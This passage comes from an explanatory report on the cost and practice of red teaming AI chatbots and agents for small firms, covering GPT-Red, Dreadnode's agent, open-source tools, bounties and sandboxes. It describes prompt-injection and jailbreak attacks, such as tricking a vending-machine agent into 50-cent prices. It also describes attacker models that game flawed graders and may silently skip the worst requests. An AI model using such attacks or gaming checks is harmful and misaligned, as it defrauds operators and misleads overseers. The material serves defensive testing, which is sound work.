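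Much of automation's advantage probably comes from persistence. In one automated session, a program failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have typed that many messages. A person working manually solved a different challenge on the twelfth message by presenting the request in an unexpected way. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and then use programs to try variations. In the furniture shop, the returns clerk could suggest ten refund tricks and an attacker model could write 50 versions of each.

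Many of the Crucible programs may have been simple scripts that worked through variations, so the study is only indirect evidence about attacker models. OpenAI's test of GPT-Red is more direct evidence.

### GPT-Red against human testers

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI used its own copy of a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest in detail.

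In each scenario, an AI agent carries out a task for a user, and the attacker controls one piece of outside material that the agent reads. The attacker has to make the agent do something specific and harmful, such as marking an email about an urgent deadline as read. OpenAI doesn't say how many scenarios its comparison covered. The original contest had 41, and its published success rates cover the 37 from its two main rounds.

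| Condition | Human contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 464 people with varied experience | One model trained to attack |
| Target | 13 models with hidden names, including GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Practice | Could see replies and try again before submitting | Could query the target and revise before submitting |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes | Reward during earlier training |
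| Concealment | Required in 34 of the 41 scenarios | Not mentioned in OpenAI's announcement |
| Reported success | 13% | 84% |

In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide from the user that anything had gone wrong, which made the contest harder. If OpenAI's copy dropped this concealment rule, GPT-Red had an easier task than the human participants.

The contestants also spread their effort over 13 models and didn't know which one they were attacking. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round and received fewer attempts than the others. The human figure therefore comes from people who had less time to learn the model's weaknesses.

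It is also unclear what the 13% represents. Wallace and colleagues call OpenAI's measure an average attack success rate, which suggests that the 13% describes a typical human attack. It does not seem to be the share of scenarios that the contestants solved between them, because the contest's results show that they beat even Claude Opus 4.5, the model that held out in the most scenarios, in 13 of 37 (35%). GPT-Red's 84% describes attacks that it had already tried out and improved. The gap between GPT-Red and a crowd of people working together is therefore probably smaller than the gap between the two numbers.

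OpenAI also gave the same task to GPT-5.5, the model from which it had built GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, it did about as well as the human testers. When it could practise on the target, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. Practice and specialised training therefore both account for part of the gap between GPT-Red and the human testers.

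Even with these reservations, GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker. The contest's scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, and it has also worked against a product in use. An AI agent from Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, chatting with customers, setting prices and ordering stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

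The furniture shop's bot has similar powers, so it could have similar weaknesses. An automated attacker also needs a lot of preparation. In this example, someone had to build a simulation that closely matched the real machine.

OpenAI promises to continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red, but its announcement doesn't name any kind of testing that only people can do. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that develop over several messages and on getting chatbots to produce forbidden content.

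MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation. These gaps matter more to the maker of a wellbeing app for teenagers than to the furniture shop, because the app's riskiest conversations may run for an hour and its worst failure would be something the chatbot says. OpenAI's 84% comes from a different kind of test, in which an agent reads one planted text and takes a wrong action.

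### What one operator can do in an afternoon

Neither comparison measures how much staff time automation saves. Dheekonda and colleagues offer some evidence in a case study of Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model that Meta released in 2025. One operator described the aims to Dreadnode's agent and wrote no code. The agent pursued 68 goals, including getting the model to produce malware, self-harm instructions and biased job advertisements. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, which took 7,727 tries.

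The study reports a headline success rate of 85%, but the grader classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 (3%) as partial ones. The other 253 ended in a refusal. The 85% matches the number of recorded "findings", 573, divided by the 674 attacks. Since only 421 attacks got full or partial compliance, the remaining 152 findings appear to be replies that the grader also classed as refusals. The number of findings with the lowest severity rating is also 152, which fits this explanation. For a company that wants to know how often the model complied, the better figure is 62%, the share of full and partial jailbreaks.

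Llama Scout was also a fairly easy target. The agent disguised many of its requests, for example by changing the language, but even undisguised attacks succeeded 80% of the time by the study's more generous measure. A newer model with stronger safeguards would probably take many more tries.

The three hours do not include checking the results. The agent rated 232 findings as critical. At ten minutes each, reading them would take a person about 39 hours, or nearly five working days. A small firm could read a sample first. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) predicts that sorting findings will become the most valuable skill in red teaming as software takes over the technical set-up.

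The run was also short because it used only a few kinds of attack and harm. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days, compared with weeks for the older method. They base this on the company's own experience and did not time expert testers on the same job. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends on context and at new kinds of system with little history of attacks.

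Sometimes the agent refuses to do the work. The model that runs it may treat the request as harmful, especially when the subject is self-harm or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Dreadnode used Kimi, a Chinese open model, for the case study because stricter models decline such tasks. The firm is still working on full evaluations of weapons and child safety. If the attacker model avoids the worst requests without saying so, the report will show few failures in those categories, and the operator could conclude that the target is safer than it is.

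### When the attacker fools the grader

Grading mistakes are a bigger problem in automated red teaming than in a fixed test. An attacker model rewarded whenever the grader reports a failure will learn to find prompts that trigger the grader's mistakes, whereas the prompts in a fixed test stay the same.

Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploited ambiguous rules during training. One target was instructed never to use emojis or decorative symbols, but the program that checked its replies also counted Chinese characters as violations. An attacker learned to win by asking for an answer in Chinese. The program recorded a successful attack even though the target had done nothing dangerous.

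The furniture shop could easily make a similar mistake. If its grader looks for the words "your refund is approved", the attacker may learn to make the bot repeat the phrase without issuing a refund. The shop would then spend time fixing a harmless fault. A grader that checks the order records is much harder to fool, because the attacker has to make the bot issue a refund.

Perez and colleagues point out that missed failures are worse than false alarms, because a person can review the replies the classifier flags and discard the false alarms, but nobody looks at the harmful replies it misses. A company can set the classifier to flag more replies, but then reviewers have more false alarms to read. In an automated loop, missed failures also steer the attacking model away from approaches that were working.

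The choice of grader matters too. Dreadnode used the same Kimi model to write the attacks and to judge the replies. If that model wrongly classifies a certain poison recipe as workable, it may generate a prompt for it and then count the answer as a success. Dreadnode's software lets people correct a verdict and then recalculates the totals, which helps if the firm has someone who knows the subject.

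OpenAI needed human review as well. When it replayed the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader reported one success, but a person who read the conversation found that this was wrong.

Even a correct verdict applies to only one run. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack on the furniture shop's bot worked only half the time before a fix, one failed attempt afterwards is weak evidence that the fix worked.

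### What people add

In all these comparisons, the attackers knew what they were trying to achieve. Crucible's users had a secret to extract, GPT-Red had a harmful action to cause and Dreadnode's agent had its 68 goals. A success rate on known goals doesn't measure how well testers discover new risks. People noticed GPT-4o imitating its users' voices even though nobody had asked them to look for that. An automated loop would have found it only if someone had already thought of grading the voice.

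People can still make discoveries by studying the output of automated red teaming. Perez and colleagues grouped the thousands of offensive replies they had collected and looked for patterns. They found that the chatbot sometimes insulted its users or repeated discriminatory jokes from its training data, which suggested what to remove from that data. A small firm could do the same with a few hundred failures from one night's run.

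There is good evidence that automated attackers can also find new methods of reaching a known goal. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with a type of prompt injection that its researchers had not seen before. After MIT Technology Review published its article, a separate team of researchers said they had come up with a very similar attack around the same time, for a contest OpenAI had organised. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found it first. People in Dziemian and colleagues' contest used the same general approach in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified.

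Expert knowledge is harder to replace, because it is needed to judge what counts as a failure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, point out that the same security tool can protect a network or break into one. The three work for Scale AI, which sells red teaming. They advise companies to have cybersecurity experts judge whether a model's code is dangerous. They also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which an attacker model rewarded only for harmful replies will not flag.

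Attacker models also cover some people and places poorly. Perez and colleagues warn that a model's training data makes it write more about some groups and topics than others, so their method needs very large numbers of questions to reach the neglected ones. Even then, it may not produce a phrase like the nationalist insults that ActiveFence's Bengali-speaking testers knew. In their study, the people who wrote questions for comparison tended to provoke the chatbot, and 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. The software often got offensive answers to innocent questions. Using both people and software would cover more of what real customers might type.

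Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red's results look promising and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. The published comparisons only partly show this. A more useful experiment would give experts and software the same budget and an open-ended brief, then count how many serious problems each found that the other missed.

Automated red teaming can be internal or external, depending on who controls it. Ahmad and colleagues say that external red teaming can increase public trust in a company's risk assessments. GPT-Red can't do that on its own, because OpenAI chooses its goals, runs it and decides which results to publish. Gray Swan, the outside company that ran the contest, has built an automated attacker called Shade, which Anthropic used in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5. If the furniture shop's engineer runs an automated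 tool on the bot, the test is internal. To get an external test, the shop would have to pay a consultant to choose the goals, run the same tool and check the findings.

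## What automation costs and which tools smaller organisations can get

Whether the shop's engineer or an outside consultant runs an automated attack on the bot, the bill has the same parts:

> Cost = set-up + (goals × attempts per goal × cost per attempt) + (review hours × hourly pay)

The costs of automated red teaming are set-up, model fees and review. Set-up means connecting the software to a safe copy of the system and writing the goals. Model fees are what suppliers charge for using the models. Each attempt needs at least three calls, one each to the attacker model, the target and the grader. Review is the time people spend checking the grader's verdicts.

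### A run for the furniture shop

Suppose the shop tests 20 goals, such as getting a refund on a sofa the customer has kept, and allows 50 attempts at each, or 1,000 in total. All three calls use GPT-6.2 Sol, which cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written on OpenAI's price list in late November 2026. The token counts in the table are assumptions. The target reads the most tokens because every call includes the shop's instructions, its returns policy and an order record.

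| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per attempt | Cost of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 | $11 |
| Target | 6,000 | 500 | $0.017 | $17 |
| Grader | 2,000 | 200 | $0.006 | $6 |
| Total | 11,000 | 1,200 | $0.034 | $34 |

Staff time costs far more than the models. Suppose the engineer needs two days for set-up, and the grader flags 60 attempts. Reviewing each of those for ten minutes, and 120 other replies for a minute each to look for failures the grader missed, takes 12 hours. At $100 an hour, the rate OpenAI reportedly paid GPT-4's testers, set-up costs $1,600 and review costs $1,200. The whole run costs $2,834, of which the models account for about 1%. When the shop tests its next version, it can skip most of the set-up and pay a little over $1,200.

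The choice of model therefore hardly affects the total. The same run would cost $136 with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, and $1.70 with GPT-6 Luna at the price OpenAI listed in September. Cheap models have also become much cheaper. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, shows that the July price cut took GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read, and the newer GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. But a weak attacker may miss faults, and a weak grader creates false alarms. Saving $30 on models would be unwise if the shop then had to pay for an extra hour of review.

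The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length, because the target model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every exchange adds 700 tokens, a 20-turn conversation makes the target read 253,000 tokens in total and costs about $0.61, or 36 times as much as a single exchange. OpenAI offers a large discount on text it has recently processed, which could cut this to about $0.17. It also takes 40% off some requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours for an answer. That delay is workable for a stored list of attacks, but not for an attacker model that has to see each reply before it writes the next message.

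### One company's estimates

Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* estimates the cost of automated attacks on Omega, the software company's own AI sales agent. Netguru used Promptfoo, a free tool that groups its tests into sets based on published lists of risks. The largest set Netguru considered had 24,780 probes (single requests to the target) and would take about five hours and cost about $1,239. A set named after the EU's AI Act had 6,300 probes and would cost about $315.

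Netguru probably calculated these figures rather than taking them from bills, since every full set comes to exactly 420 probes for each type of weakness and about 80 probes a minute. It also assumed that each probe used 5,000 tokens at $10 per million. If nine-tenths of those tokens were text the model read, the largest set would cost about $350 at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices. But an agent that calls several tools before it answers could easily use more than 5,000 tokens, so a firm should measure a few of its own probes before it sets a budget.

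Netguru gives no figure for staff time. If the grader flagged 5% of the largest set, staff would have 1,239 findings to read. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, reading them would cost about $10,300, more than eight times Netguru's estimate of the model costs.

Netguru also tried a reduced version with five test cases for each type of weakness and only three attack strategies, which cut the cost of the AI Act set from $315 to $61. A smaller sample can miss faults and may produce more false alarms, so each result needs more careful checking. Netguru suggests running a few tests of every type first and then concentrating on the types with the worst results. The shop, for example, would spend most of its review time on refunds if the first 100 probes showed that the bot protected customers' addresses well.

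### PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo

Dheekonda and colleagues list Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's garak and Promptfoo among the most widely used tools for automated red teaming. All three are free and licensed for commercial use, but a firm using them still pays for most of the model calls. The licences and release dates in this table come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them from the code-sharing site GitHub on 9 November.

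| Tool | Main use | Skill needed | Licence | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Attacking a finished application and grading its replies | Command line and a settings file, sometimes a little code | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) |
| garak | Scanning a model for many known weaknesses | Command line | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) |
| PyRIT | Building custom attacks, including long conversations | Python and a good knowledge of attacks | MIT | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) |

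Promptfoo is the best starting point for the furniture shop because it can attack the whole bot, not just the model underneath. The user lists the target and the kinds of attack in a settings file, and Promptfoo writes the prompts, sends them and grades the replies. Netguru found this fairly quick to set up. Its staff connected Promptfoo to Omega with a short Python program, switched Omega to simulated versions of its outside services, and started the attack with one command. The shop would need similar simulations so that a successful attack didn't refund real money.

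The free version of Promptfoo allows 10,000 probes a month. The shop's 1,000 attempts fit within that limit if each is a single message, but 1,000 conversations of 20 messages would exceed it. Netguru's largest set would use almost two and a half months' allowance. Larger customers can buy more probes, at prices that depend on the size of their team. The company says some of its tests also need a model to write the attacks and grade the replies.

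OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026, according to Cankurt's *Promptfoo*. The tool remains open source under the MIT licence, according to the project's page. The purchase creates a conflict of interest, because Promptfoo also tests models from competitors such as Anthropic and Google, and deployers might use the results to choose a supplier. Anyone can read the public code to see how the tool scores each model, and the licence lets users keep the current version if OpenAI changes its plans. Outsiders would find it harder to check any attack-writing or grading that runs on the company's servers.

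Nvidia's garak works more like a virus scanner. Its probes send prompts designed to expose known weaknesses, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and false statements, and its detectors check the replies for signs of failure. Garak is most useful to a small developer that fine-tunes an open model, because the developer can run the same scan before and after training to see whether the model's refusals have weakened. The shop would learn less from it, because a general scanner doesn't include the shop's own criteria for fraudulent refunds.

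PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a set of components for programmers that works with text, images, audio and video. Some components disguise a prompt, for example by translating or encoding it, some carry on a long conversation, and others score the result. The user has to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine the components. Dheekonda and colleagues, whose employer sells a competing product, say that operators spend weeks building attacks this way. This is consistent with Netguru's experience, because Netguru ran ready-made tests and they are describing custom attacks. A consultant who tests many chatbots can reuse custom attacks, while the shop's engineer would probably use them only once.

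Paid products are hard to compare on price. Agent Security Index looked at six commercial platforms and found published prices for only one, Enkrypt AI, which has a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. The cheaper paid plan costs about as much as an hour and a half of expert review at $100 an hour, so it would be worth buying if it saved a small firm two hours of sorting findings each month. The market is also changing quickly, so a small firm should check that it can export its tests before it commits to a product. In November, for example, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose red-teaming agent Dheekonda and colleagues describe.

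### Who can use GPT-Red

Outsiders can't use GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other AI models. When it announced the model, OpenAI described its automated red-teaming models as "internal-only". It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that malicious users can't exploit the skills it has learned. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous for anyone else to use.

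OpenAI's developer guide, *Red teaming*, directs developers to Promptfoo. It also mentions a service called OpenAI Red Teaming, which customers may use only on code and other assets that they own or have permission to test. The similar name is not evidence that these customers get access to GPT-Red.

Deployers still benefit indirectly from GPT-Red because OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user types the malicious instruction, succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. A shop whose bot runs on this model gets that protection at no extra cost, but it still has to test its own refund rules.

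A small firm can also use an ordinary model as its attacker. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which was told to attack but had no special training, in ten scenarios where the goal was to make a coding agent leak private data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. A firm without GPT-Red should therefore expect to pay for more attempts per success. At a few cents an attempt, it can afford many, though an ordinary model may still miss some faults.

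### The price of 700,000 GPU-hours

The shop's $34 would buy only a tiny fraction of the computing that a leading developer uses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics chip, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. The A100 is an Nvidia chip from 2020, and the "e" presumably stands for "equivalent", so an hour on a faster chip would count as several A100 hours. This much work would take a single A100 about 80 years, or a thousand of them about 29 days.

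Thunder Compute, which rents out such chips itself, compared other companies' A100 prices in late November 2026. The totals below multiply them by 700,000.

| Provider | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 700,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | $0.59 | $0.4 million |
| Lambda | $1.99 | $1.4 million |
| Amazon | $2.74 | $1.9 million |
| Google | $3.67 | $2.6 million |

Vast.ai's price is the median from only two hosts, who could hardly supply a thousand chips, so $1.4 million to $2.6 million is a more realistic range for an outside customer. OpenAI may have paid less, since it uses computing at enormous scale and newer chips tend to do more work per dollar. None of these totals includes the researchers' salaries or the cost of training GPT-Red. That training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that teaches a base model how to behave.

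The search did find a serious weakness. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps each. With blocking switched off, the attacker could complete 83.0% of the tasks with the model's help. The model's normal score is 83.6%, so the jailbreak had barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

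That 0% figure applies to one jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found other jailbreaks in every round of its testing, though its experts could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which real attackers can't. A large automated search can therefore leave gaps that skilled people find quickly.

Ofcom's fictional exercise needs far less computing. Running the four A100s that Ofcom gave as a minimum day and night for the five-day test week would take 480 GPU-hours and cost about $950 to $1,800 at Lambda's and Google's prices. The staff time would cost about $114,000 at $100 an hour, which supports Ofcom's decision to leave out computing costs.

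### How much labour automation can save

Automation can save a large part of that staff time, but it can save more than half only if it also takes over the analysis. Of Ofcom's 143 person-days, running the tests takes 55 and analysing the results takes 30. The table shows how many person-days remain if software does some or all of this work. The last row is an invented case in which faster testing produces more findings to analyse.

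| Assumption | Person-days left | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's estimate | 143 | none |
| No staff time to run tests | 88 | 38% |
| No staff time to run tests or analyse results | 58 | 59% |
| 10 days to run tests and 40 to analyse results | 108 | 24% |

Ofcom's figure already assumes that software writes most of the prompts and sorts the replies. The table therefore shows how much work a firm could save by automating further, rather than by switching from a fully manual campaign.

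The 55 days now look too high. One operator using Dreadnode's agent made 7,727 attempts in about three hours. Ofcom's chatbot also produces images, which take longer to generate and check, but ten technologists would be unlikely to need a week each to run 10,000 prompts today. With current tools, the same exercise would probably take close to 88 person-days in total.

Removing the 30 days of analysis is much less realistic, because someone still has to check the findings the software rates as serious. Eating-disorder content is especially hard to judge, since a diet plan may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. A better grader would make fewer mistakes, but the service would need a specialist to check whether it was better.

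The remaining 58 days cover assembling the team, setting objectives, inventing scenarios and writing the report. Software can help here too. Dreadnode's agent already plans attacks and drafts findings, and a language model can take a minute to invent dozens of users for testers to impersonate. If this halved the time for the scenarios and the report, the 58 days would fall to 40. The service would still have to agree on what counts as harmful, and its managers would have to decide what to fix.

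Automation also saves less on the people who are hardest to hire. Ofcom estimates that the harm specialist works 33 days but spends none of them running the tests, so a firm that hires an outside expert for this role would still pay for all 33 days if it automated that phase.

### Cheaper basic tests and dearer thorough ones

For a small deployer such as the furniture shop, the fall in the price of basic tests matters most. Its system's most likely faults are simple, and it can now run 1,000 attacks to look for them for less than the price of a chair, plus a few days of staff time. OpenAI and other suppliers pay for the expensive search for universal jailbreaks in their own models.

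Fraudsters can use the same free tools, and the shop pays for the bot's replies to them. At the prices in the worked example, running an attacker and grader costs them 1.7 cents per attempt, so a bogus refund on a $600 sofa would cover about 35,000 attempts. The shop should limit how many messages one customer can send and have a person approve large refunds. Both measures are cheap and still work against attacks that the shop's tests missed.

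A small developer of a highly capable model, by contrast, has no supplier to search for universal jailbreaks on its behalf, and the standard set by the largest companies is rising. OpenAI describes its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. If a ten-person firm values its time at $800 per person-day, a year's work by its entire staff is worth $1.76 million. A search as large as OpenAI's would cost about four-fifths of that at Lambda's price.

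The firm could run a search one-hundredth the size for about $14,000. It would have no good way to judge what it had missed, because OpenAI has published the total computing time but not how quickly the search found its best jailbreak. The UK institute's results suggest that the firm might do better spending part of the money on a few days with a skilled red teamer, if it can find one.

The firm's release plans also matter. If customers can reach the model only through the firm's servers, the firm can add filters, watch for attacks and fix new jailbreaks as they appear. If customers can download the model, they can remove its safeguards by retraining it, so even finding every jailbreak would offer little protection. In that case, the firm should first spend its testing money on finding out what the model can do without safeguards.

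## Bounties, shared testing and legal relief for smaller developers

A firm that can't afford several days of a skilled red teamer's time can offer to pay only for the faults that outsiders find. Bug bounties of this kind are common in software security, and AI companies have extended them to harmful replies and jailbreaks. Adobe, for example, offers up to $15,000 for the most serious faults in its AI features. The cost of a bounty has four parts:

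> Cost = set-up + (accepted findings × reward) + (all submissions × sorting time × hourly pay) + platform fee

The firm sets the reward for each finding, but the number of findings depends on the testers and on how flawed the product is. If the furniture shop offers $200 for every new way of getting an undeserved refund from its chatbot, five findings cost $1,000 and 50 cost $10,000. The shop should therefore fix the faults it can find cheaply before it offers rewards for the rest.

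### Snap's list of forbidden pictures

Before Snap launched its first text-to-image product, it listed more than 100 pictures that the product should never make and set a bounty for each. The list covered eight kinds of harmful image, including violence, self-harm and eating disorders. Testers who got the product to make one of these pictures captured a "flag", a term from hacking contests. One tester obtained a drawing of a sad, overweight girl looking at a thinner version of herself in a mirror by asking for an unhappy young woman "with round shapes".

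Snap set the task and judged the results. According to HackerOne, the bounty company that ran the exercise, Snap's legal, policy, moderation and safety staff helped to design it. When several testers produced the same picture, Snap paid the bounty for the most realistic version. It also paid bonuses for other attempts it could use as data. The prompts went into Snap's safety benchmark, so some of the money bought a reusable test.

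HackerOne doesn't disclose how much the testers were paid, and the total would have been hard to forecast because HackerOne and Snap kept changing the bounties to hold the testers' interest. A second exercise had ten flags, which were harder and paid more, and only four of the 21 testers captured any. That cost Snap little, but testers who earn nothing may not come back.

Snap removed each flag once someone had captured it, and a small firm can copy this rule to limit its bill. If the shop lists ten flags and pays $200 once for each, it will spend at most $2,000 on flags. Each flag has to be specific, such as "a refund on order 1047, which arrived undamaged". The drawback is that testers look only for what is on the list, so the shop could set aside a small extra bonus for a serious fault it hadn't thought of.

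### A public arena with a fixed prize fund

A contest with a fixed prize fund makes the total payout predictable, because the testers share the same sum however many faults they find. Gray Swan runs a public arena where people attack AI models for prizes. Its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules of one such contest, held in March and April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 in prizes.

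| What the prize rewarded | Amount |
|---|---|
| Breaking the most targets | $86,000 |
| A share in a pool for every break | $45,000 |
| Being first to break all of a week's targets on one model | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that a model refused | $10,000 |
| A first successful break by a newcomer | $5,000 |

Gray Swan wrote the targets, such as making an agent carry out a forbidden transaction, and contestants had to write their attacks by hand. AI judges decided within moments whether an attack had worked, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

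The contest was cheap for the number of attacks it produced. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of them successful. If the sponsors paid out the whole fund, each success cost them less than $3 in prizes. That excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the judges and generating the models' replies. At the 1.7 cents per reply assumed for the furniture shop's bot, 1.8 million replies would cost about $31,000.

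The testers carried most of the financial risk. Thousands took part, but Gray Swan paid only 161 of them, who received an average of about $1,070 each. Testers also couldn't know in advance how much an individual break would earn, because each round's breaks shared a fixed pool. Each break was worth $5 if contestants made 3,000 in a round, but only $1 if they made 15,000.

About 15,000 people use the arena, according to Forbes' translated article *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, though Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* now gives more than 23,000. Forbes interviewed one of them, a 23-year-old security engineer who started because he enjoyed watching the models fail. He had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge.

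A small firm would struggle to attract people on those terms. Contestants in 2025 could attack famous models, climb a public ranking and win job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. A furniture shop testing its refund bot could offer none of this, so it would probably have to pay more per finding. Most of Gray Swan's revenue comes from the leading AI laboratories, and Forbes describes its 20 or so other customers as large businesses. In its *Latest News* for October 2026, Gray Swan announced a redesigned arena and a $300,000 challenge to attract new testers, again with leading laboratories.

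Contest rules can also leave testers unsure which faults will qualify. OpenAI offered $500,000 in 2025 for new faults in its open gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025) objected in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it was unclear which faults were already known. A tester could spend a week on a real fault and earn nothing because OpenAI already knew about it.

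A firm that uses an arena should ask how the attacks will be used afterwards. Contestants were told in the 2025 rules that Gray Swan did not train its defences on their attacks. Forbes reports that the company now uses arena data to train its automated attacker and Cygnal, a product that blocks harmful replies. This may improve the products, but attacks on a small firm's bot also reveal the bot's weaknesses.

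### Why sorting submissions still takes staff

Bounties for ordinary software show how quickly sorting reports can become the largest cost. curl, a free program for transferring data, ran a bounty from 2019 until January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to describe real faults. From 2025 the share was below 5%, and the number of reports doubled in a year. Many submitters had used AI to write their reports and could not answer questions about them.

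The table applies those two rates to a bounty in which the shop accepts ten findings at $200 each. It assumes each submission takes half an hour to check and the checker's time is worth $100 an hour.

| Share of submissions that are valid | Submissions | Rewards | Sorting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67 | $2,000 | $3,350 | $5,350 |
| 5% | 200 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |

The shop receives the same ten findings in both cases, but with the lower rate its engineer spends 100 hours reading submissions, including 95 on worthless reports.

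Several organisations have stopped or paused their bounties for this reason. In *The Wonders of AI*, Costa announced in May that Turso, a small database company, would no longer pay $1,000 for bugs that corrupt data. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* quotes Turso's complaint that a bad report takes about a minute to generate and hours to read. Google paused a bounty for its open-source software on 1 October because it had received a surge of automated reports, the vast majority of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

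Chatbot faults may be even harder to sort than software bugs. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne says the usual method, repeating the attack to see whether it works, fails with generative AI because the model gives a different answer each time. Large developers have staff to sort reports. OpenAI, for example, sends them to its own safety and security bounty teams. Anthropic limits its bounty for universal jailbreaks to testers it has accepted and gives them free access to a model to practise on.

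A small firm can follow Anthropic's example and invite five or ten testers instead of opening the bounty to everyone. It can also require evidence that is quick to check. The shop, for example, could give each tester a set of invented orders and use the order records to reject most of the bad submissions automatically. Automatic checks wouldn't work for a wellbeing app, because someone has to read each conversation and decide whether the advice was dangerous.

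### Programmes that offer free or subsidised help

Governments pay for some of the most thorough testing, but mainly of advanced models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements with the American and British institutes that include testing for national-security risks and joint work on methods. The institutes are unlikely to test a refund bot, so small firms benefit mostly from what they publish, such as the UK institute's free testing software. NIST, the American centre's parent agency, has also published an analysis of the Gray Swan contest that OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red.

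Singapore has a programme for firms that build or deploy AI applications. Its government agency IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began with a pilot in February 2025, which paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that the permanent version opened on 7 July 2025. The organisers introduce deployers to testing firms but don't supply a test environment, despite the name "sandbox". The chosen firm runs the tests on its own systems or the deployer's.

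AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains who can join. The application must use a large language model or something similar, and it must be in use or on its way to launch. It must also give the organisers something new to learn about, such as an industry or type of risk. The rules set no limit on an organisation's size, but an ordinary customer-service bot might not be new enough to qualify. The furniture shop would have a better chance because its bot can issue refunds, which makes it an AI agent, and the foundation named agents as an area of interest.

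The organisers provide guidance and introductions for free, but a testing firm may charge, and is more likely to if it has already done a free test through the programme. In 2025 the organisers were "working towards" paying part of the fee, with preference for tests carried out in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation now tells applicants to choose a partner through "commercial discussions" and to finish the tests and a public case study within three months. The test results stay confidential. Writing the case study takes staff time.

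The AI Verify Foundation doesn't break down participants by size, so it is unclear how many small firms have used the programme. The foundation's *What's next?* quotes a pilot participant who complained of "too much headache" over the cost and complexity of testing, especially for organisations without deep expertise in language models.

Another Singaporean scheme does reach small firms, but it helps them pay for AI products and leaves them to fund the testing themselves. IMDA expected its GenAI Sandbox 2.0 to support more than 300 small and medium-sized companies, with grants of up to 50% to try out an AI product for three months.

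The European Union gives small companies stronger rights. Its AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision. Small and medium-sized companies based in the EU, including start-ups, get priority and free access, although a regulator may recover exceptional costs. They also receive advice and documents that help to prove compliance. They still need their own testers. Access also depends on where a company is based, because member states have set up sandboxes at different speeds.

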